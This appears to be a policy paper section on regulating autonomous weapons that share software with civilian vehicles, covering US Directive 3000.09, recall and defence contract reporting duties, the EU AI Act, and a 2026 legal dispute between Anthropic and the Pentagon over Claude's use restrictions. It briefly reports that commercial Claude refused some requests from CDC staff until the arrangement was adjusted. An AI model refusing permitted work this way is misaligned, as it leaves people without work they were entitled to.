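The US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the version of 25 January 2023. That version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement in advance, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

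Like the UN draft, the directive limits the time and area of an attack. These limits must match the commander's intentions, and a weapon that can't complete its attack within them must break off or ask the operator for further instructions. Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators must have controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

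Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, in addition to the usual legal review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before the forces can field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' approval when there is an urgent military need.

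Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

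The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for a person to judge each one. It also seems to cover Patriot in automatic mode, the type of system that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. An aircraft counts as equipment under this rule, even with a pilot inside.

The directive forbids a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to choose a new target by itself if it loses contact with its operator. This useful safeguard is stricter than the UN draft's choice between a stop command and a self-destruct mechanism. But the exemption depends on who selected the target, which may be disputed. A developer could argue that the commander selected the blue truck by describing it, even though the drone decided which vehicle fitted the description.

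The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. The drone boats that idled off California in 2025 would not have needed approval under it, even though their software also ran in weapons. If the Navy arms such a boat, the directive applies to the armed version, and the senior reviews are also required if the software will choose targets and no exemption applies.

### Updates, new vehicles and civilian parts

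Both texts focus on weapons, so whether a change to shared software gets a new review depends on how the change affects a particular weapon.

| Change | UN experts' text | US directive, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a weapon's software | The December draft recommends a review if targeting or effects change significantly; the experts later failed to agree on this | New tests; a new senior review if the weapon now differs substantially from the approved one |
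| Approved software on a new type of armed vehicle | Legal review of the new weapon, under each state's existing duties | New tests; a senior review if the mission or surroundings differ substantially, unless an exemption applies |
| Civilian component built into a weapon | Reviewed as part of the weapon | Tested and reviewed as part of the weapon |
| Update to the civilian product alone | None | None |

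The directive is the more demanding of the two on updates. It requires developers to retest after changes to make sure safety features still work. It also calls for a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The weak point is that someone has to decide, for every release, whether the differences are substantial.

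Suppose a supplier updates a weapon's model every month, and each update changes 1% of its targeting decisions. No single update looks substantial, but after a year up to 12% of the decisions could differ from the approved version's. Reviewers can catch this drift only if they compare each release with the last version they approved rather than with the previous month's.

Interchangeable software creates more combinations of program and aircraft to assess. Three mission programs for the Air Force's two new drones make six combinations, and monthly updates to each program for both aircraft would add 72 a year. Officials could not hold a full senior review of each one, so they would have to rely on automated tests and the supplier's account of the changes.

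A component first made for civilian use gets no exemption, and the chair's emphasis on capability prevents a company from arguing that it designed the software for taxis. It is harder to find out that the component has changed. In the earlier invented example, an update meant for taxis caused a drone to attack a tent. That update would clearly count as a significant change to targeting, but the reviewers would have no reason to examine it unless the supplier told the drone's maker about it. The December draft encourages states to exchange information about their reviews, with allowances for commercial secrets, but does not require suppliers to tell manufacturers about updates.

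Neither text provides for a review of a software platform by itself, but both could cover an orchestration layer once it is in use. The UN definition covers a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, and the Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes the equipment that a weapon needs. Officials could therefore treat Lattice, or Scout AI's Fury, together with the armed drones it directs as one autonomous weapon. Neither definition would cover a copy of the software that coordinates only unarmed boats.

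Assessing each weapon separately makes legal sense because a perception model has no target until someone connects it to a weapon, and the same error rate may be acceptable on an empty sea but unlawful in a town. But separate reviews leave out how many weapons could fail together. Ten teams could each approve a weapon containing the same model without having to consider what happens if all ten weapons misidentify a new kind of vehicle in the same week.

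A defence ministry could close part of this gap without a treaty by keeping a list of which weapons contain which shared components and requiring suppliers by contract to report every change to those components. When a component changed, the ministry would then check every weapon that contains it, including those whose own makers had changed nothing.

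## Different laws for the same software in civilian and military machines

Weapons reviews can examine a shared component before it enters service. If a fault appears later, the law that applies depends on which machine contains the component. Suppose a supplier sells the same perception module to a carmaker and to the maker of an armed drone. After a near miss on a motorway, the carmaker's engineers discover that the module doesn't recognise people wrapped in foil emergency blankets. A car could drive into an injured person at a crash scene. The drone is meant to call off an attack if it detects people near the target, but it could fail to detect casualties wrapped in these blankets and attack anyway.

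### Warning the car's owner

Under the U.S. Code (2015), a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety must notify the government and the cars' owners and provide a remedy. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires it to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of that decision. Every perception model misses something, so engineers could argue for months about whether a rare mistake is a defect or a known limitation before the five days begin.

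If the company doesn't act, the Secretary of Transportation can decide whether there is a safety defect after hearing the company's arguments. If the Secretary finds one, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to order the company to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the defect.

The carmaker can't avoid these duties by blaming its supplier. *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the carmaker responsible for any original equipment in the car, which would include the module. If several carmakers had installed the module, the supplier would have to file its own report too. US recall law can therefore cover a shared component in different road vehicles, but not in other machines.

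The EU, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement that the United States has not joined. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers itself but a driver must be ready to take over. A broader draft on automated driving, from early 2026, would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to record which software each type of vehicle runs and to check whether an update affects functions that the authorities have approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. The software records would help a carmaker trace the faulty module through its cars, but they don't cover drones.

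### Warning the drone's user

US recall law covers vehicles made mainly for public roads, so the drone's user would not receive a recall notice. The FAA can order repairs to airliners, as it did with the A320, but the armed forces oversee the airworthiness of their own aircraft.

A standard clause in Pentagon contracts fills part of the gap. DFARS's *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023) requires a contractor to tell the government's contracting officers about deficiencies that may have a "safety impact", meaning a death, a permanent disability, an injury or illness that needs hospital treatment, the loss of a weapon system, or more than $1 million in property damage. It must do so within 72 hours of discovering the deficiency or receiving credible information about it. Within five working days, it must also send a written account that identifies the items known to be affected.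 The contractor must include the same duty in subcontracts for parts integral to a system, even commercial ones, so the duty should reach the module's supplier.

Someone therefore probably has to warn the Pentagon, possibly before the carmaker's recall report is due. But the warning goes to contracting officers, and the clause includes no procedure for passing it on to the soldiers who operate the drone.

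The warning also depends on someone connecting the two products. A carmaker with no defence contract has no duty under the clause. Even if the supplier's engineers connect them, the supplier could argue that the drone has different cameras or retrained weights, so a car's mistake on a motorway is not credible information about the drone. Under one provision, a notice does not count as an admission of responsibility, which gives the supplier less reason to stay silent.

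Some military purchases may lack the clause. The Army hired Scout AI and two other companies for its squad vehicles through "other transaction" agreements, which generally don't have to include the Pentagon's standard clauses. Such an agreement would impose the duty only if the negotiators had added it.

| Machine with the faulty module | Who must receive a warning | Who can order a repair |
|---|---|---|
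| Car in the United States | NHTSA, owners, purchasers and dealers | Secretary of Transportation |
| Car in the EU | The approval authority, and owners if there is a recall | National authorities |
| US military drone | Contracting officers, if the contract has the clause | The military customer, under its contract |
| Drone sold directly to another country | Whoever the contract names | The foreign customer, under its contract |

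### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act seems a natural way to close this gap, because it regulates AI systems in many kinds of product. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. These requirements resemble the conditions for meaningful human control.

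The EU AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to cars or to machines used only by the military. The Act leaves cars to EU vehicle law and only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. It excludes AI systems that companies supply or armies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The exclusion is narrower for dual-use software. If a supplier markets one system for both civilian and military purposes, the Act covers the system, and the supplier must meet any requirements that apply to its civilian use. The Act still does not cover an army's use of a civilian product for military purposes. The supplier might therefore have to document and test the module for civilian customers, while the drone's operators would have no right under the Act to the same oversight.

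If a city also used the module as a safety component in its traffic control system, a use the Act lists as high-risk, the oversight duty would apply. The supplier would also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. But an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as this one, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after those dates, the Act will not require the supplier to tell the drone's operators what it tells the city.

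### Secrecy and export rules

Within the United States, those responsible for the drone can learn about a fault in the car's software fairly easily, because NHTSA publishes recall reports. Sending a warning abroad is harder, because US arms export rules control technical information needed to operate, repair or modify a weapon. A notice that version 4.2 fails to detect people in foil blankets probably contains no such information, but instructions for adjusting the drone's target recognition could require a licence.

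Secrecy is a bigger obstacle if the defect first appears in the drone. Engineers can't show classified footage to colleagues without clearance. Under the arms export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in the same American office can count as an export. Recall law applies regardless of where a manufacturer learned of a defect. A supplier could therefore have to warn carmakers about a defect without being able to show them its evidence.

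It could often avoid this problem by reproducing the fault with ordinary photographs of people in foil blankets and reporting that result, but only if someone with access to the military evidence knew that cars used the same module.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even when warned promptly, the drone's user still needs the supplier to fix the model, because usually only the company that trained a model can retrain it. A 2026 dispute over the language model Claude raised the question of how much control such a supplier may keep.

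US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those too, and it refused. In March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

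The government argues that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that he doubted the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. But he argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of software that missions depend on.

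Anthropic held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also confirmed that it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's technical control as very limited. The company can't access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed, and it can't see what users ask. The restrictions existed only in the contract. To change the software, Anthropic must train a new model, which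 the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the one before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas had said at the hearing that AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

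Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

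The two courts disagree less about the technology than it seems from their rulings, because they considered different versions of the model. Lin considered the installed version, which Anthropic can't change, and the appeals court considered the next one, which only Anthropic can make. The Pentagon can test a new version and reject it if it is bad, but it must then keep the old one or find another supplier.

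### How much applies to vehicle software

Suppliers of vehicle software may have more direct control than Anthropic does, because many can send over-the-air updates to machines in service. Applied Intuition updated the Army's squad vehicle during exercises. If a supplier can update a weapon's software without the military testing the new version first, the fear that it could alter the weapon during an operation has a stronger technical basis than it had with Claude. If the military tests and installs every release itself, the supplier's position is much closer to Anthropic's.

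The restrictions would probably differ too. Claude can do so many things that Anthropic had to name the uses it forbade. A perception module does one job, so its supplier would be more likely to restrict the conditions in which it could be used, for example by ruling out attacks near people until the supplier had fixed the foil-blanket fault.

The appeals ruling could make a supplier hesitate to impose such a limit. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, notes that the majority read "deny" as declining to grant or allow something. On that reading, a temporary safety restriction might also make its supplier a supply-chain risk. The court didn't consider a restriction based on a defect, and the Pentagon would have good reason to welcome an honest warning. But a cautious supplier might now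 offer advice instead of imposing a limit. The military would then keep the final decision, as the government wants, but the drone could keep attacking if nobody acted on the advice.

The case also shows that a large organisation may be slow to remove software when it doesn't know exactly where it is used. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, compared with three days for nearly all the A320 repairs, although it had to replace a supplier and not just restore an earlier version. The appeals court accepted a complete ban partly because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. A list of those uses would have made a narrower measure easier.

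### Four proposals and their costs

The following four proposals are the author's own, although each builds on an existing practice.

**A register of common components** would expand the earlier suggested list of components that weapons share. It would also cover civilian products and the models from which developers adapted each module. It would build on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the US government began promoting for its suppliers in 2021. Current recall law allows gaps in such records. Wood (1979), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, explained for NHTSA that makers of replacement equipment need only notify owners "to the best of their abilities".

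The register's main risk is to security, since a list of weapons with the same weakness would be extremely useful to an enemy. The defence ministry could keep the military entries to itself, so the supplier's civilian staff never saw them. The register also couldn't show whether an adapted model still had the original's fault, so each customer would have to test for it.

**Shared incident reporting** would extend the 72-hour clause by requiring a supplier that found a safety defect in one product to warn every civilian and military customer with the same component. Information about robots is especially patchy. For one safety concern, Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull.

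Reporting takes time. According to PolicyRisk's *DoD's 64-Hour Paperwork Nightmare for Defense Safety*, the government estimates that all the Pentagon's quality-assurance reporting, of which the 72-hour clause is only one part, takes 62,761 respondents 16.3 million hours a year, or about 259 hours each. Too many warnings could also hide the important ones. Suppose a supplier's software is in 40 products, each of which reveals ten defects a year. Telling the makers of all the other products about every defect would take 15,600 notices. If the register showed that each defect affected only four other products, 1,600 would be enough. Some details would have to stay secret, because soldiers who learned of the foil-blanket fault could use blankets to hide from the drone.

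Separate update channels would prevent one bad release or hacked server from affecting both cars and weapons. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude by making dedicated models for national security users. Using a civilian version for government work can also cause problems. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

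Separate channels also delay repairs. If the military installed each release 30 days after carmakers did, a fault that appeared on the road within a week would never reach the drone, but the correction for foil blankets would also arrive 30 days late. The military could reduce this danger by immediately suspending attacks near people while it tested the new version. Another problem is ethical, because road users would in effect be testing software for weapons without having agreed to it. Separate channels also wouldn't remove a fault already present in both products.

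**A limit on dependence** would cap the share of an important function, such as target recognition, that one supplier may provide. Dependence is a risk even when the software works. In the Anthropic dispute, a single decision excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems. A supplier's bankruptcy could have the same effect.

A cap means paying for and testing a second product, which may share many of the first one's errors. It could also reduce the benefits of buying in bulk. Privacy International reports that combining the Army's Anduril purchases removed charges on subcontracts and shortened purchasing times. Smaller countries would find a cap harder to afford. Australia has committed A$1.7 billion over five years to Anduril's Ghost Shark submarines, and a second fleet with different software would add greatly to that cost.

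A cheaper rule would limit how long replacing a supplier may take. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but the Pentagon still planned for a transition of up to six months. An armed force could set a limit of, say, 30 days for software that selects targets, and test it in a yearly exercise with the second supplier's product.
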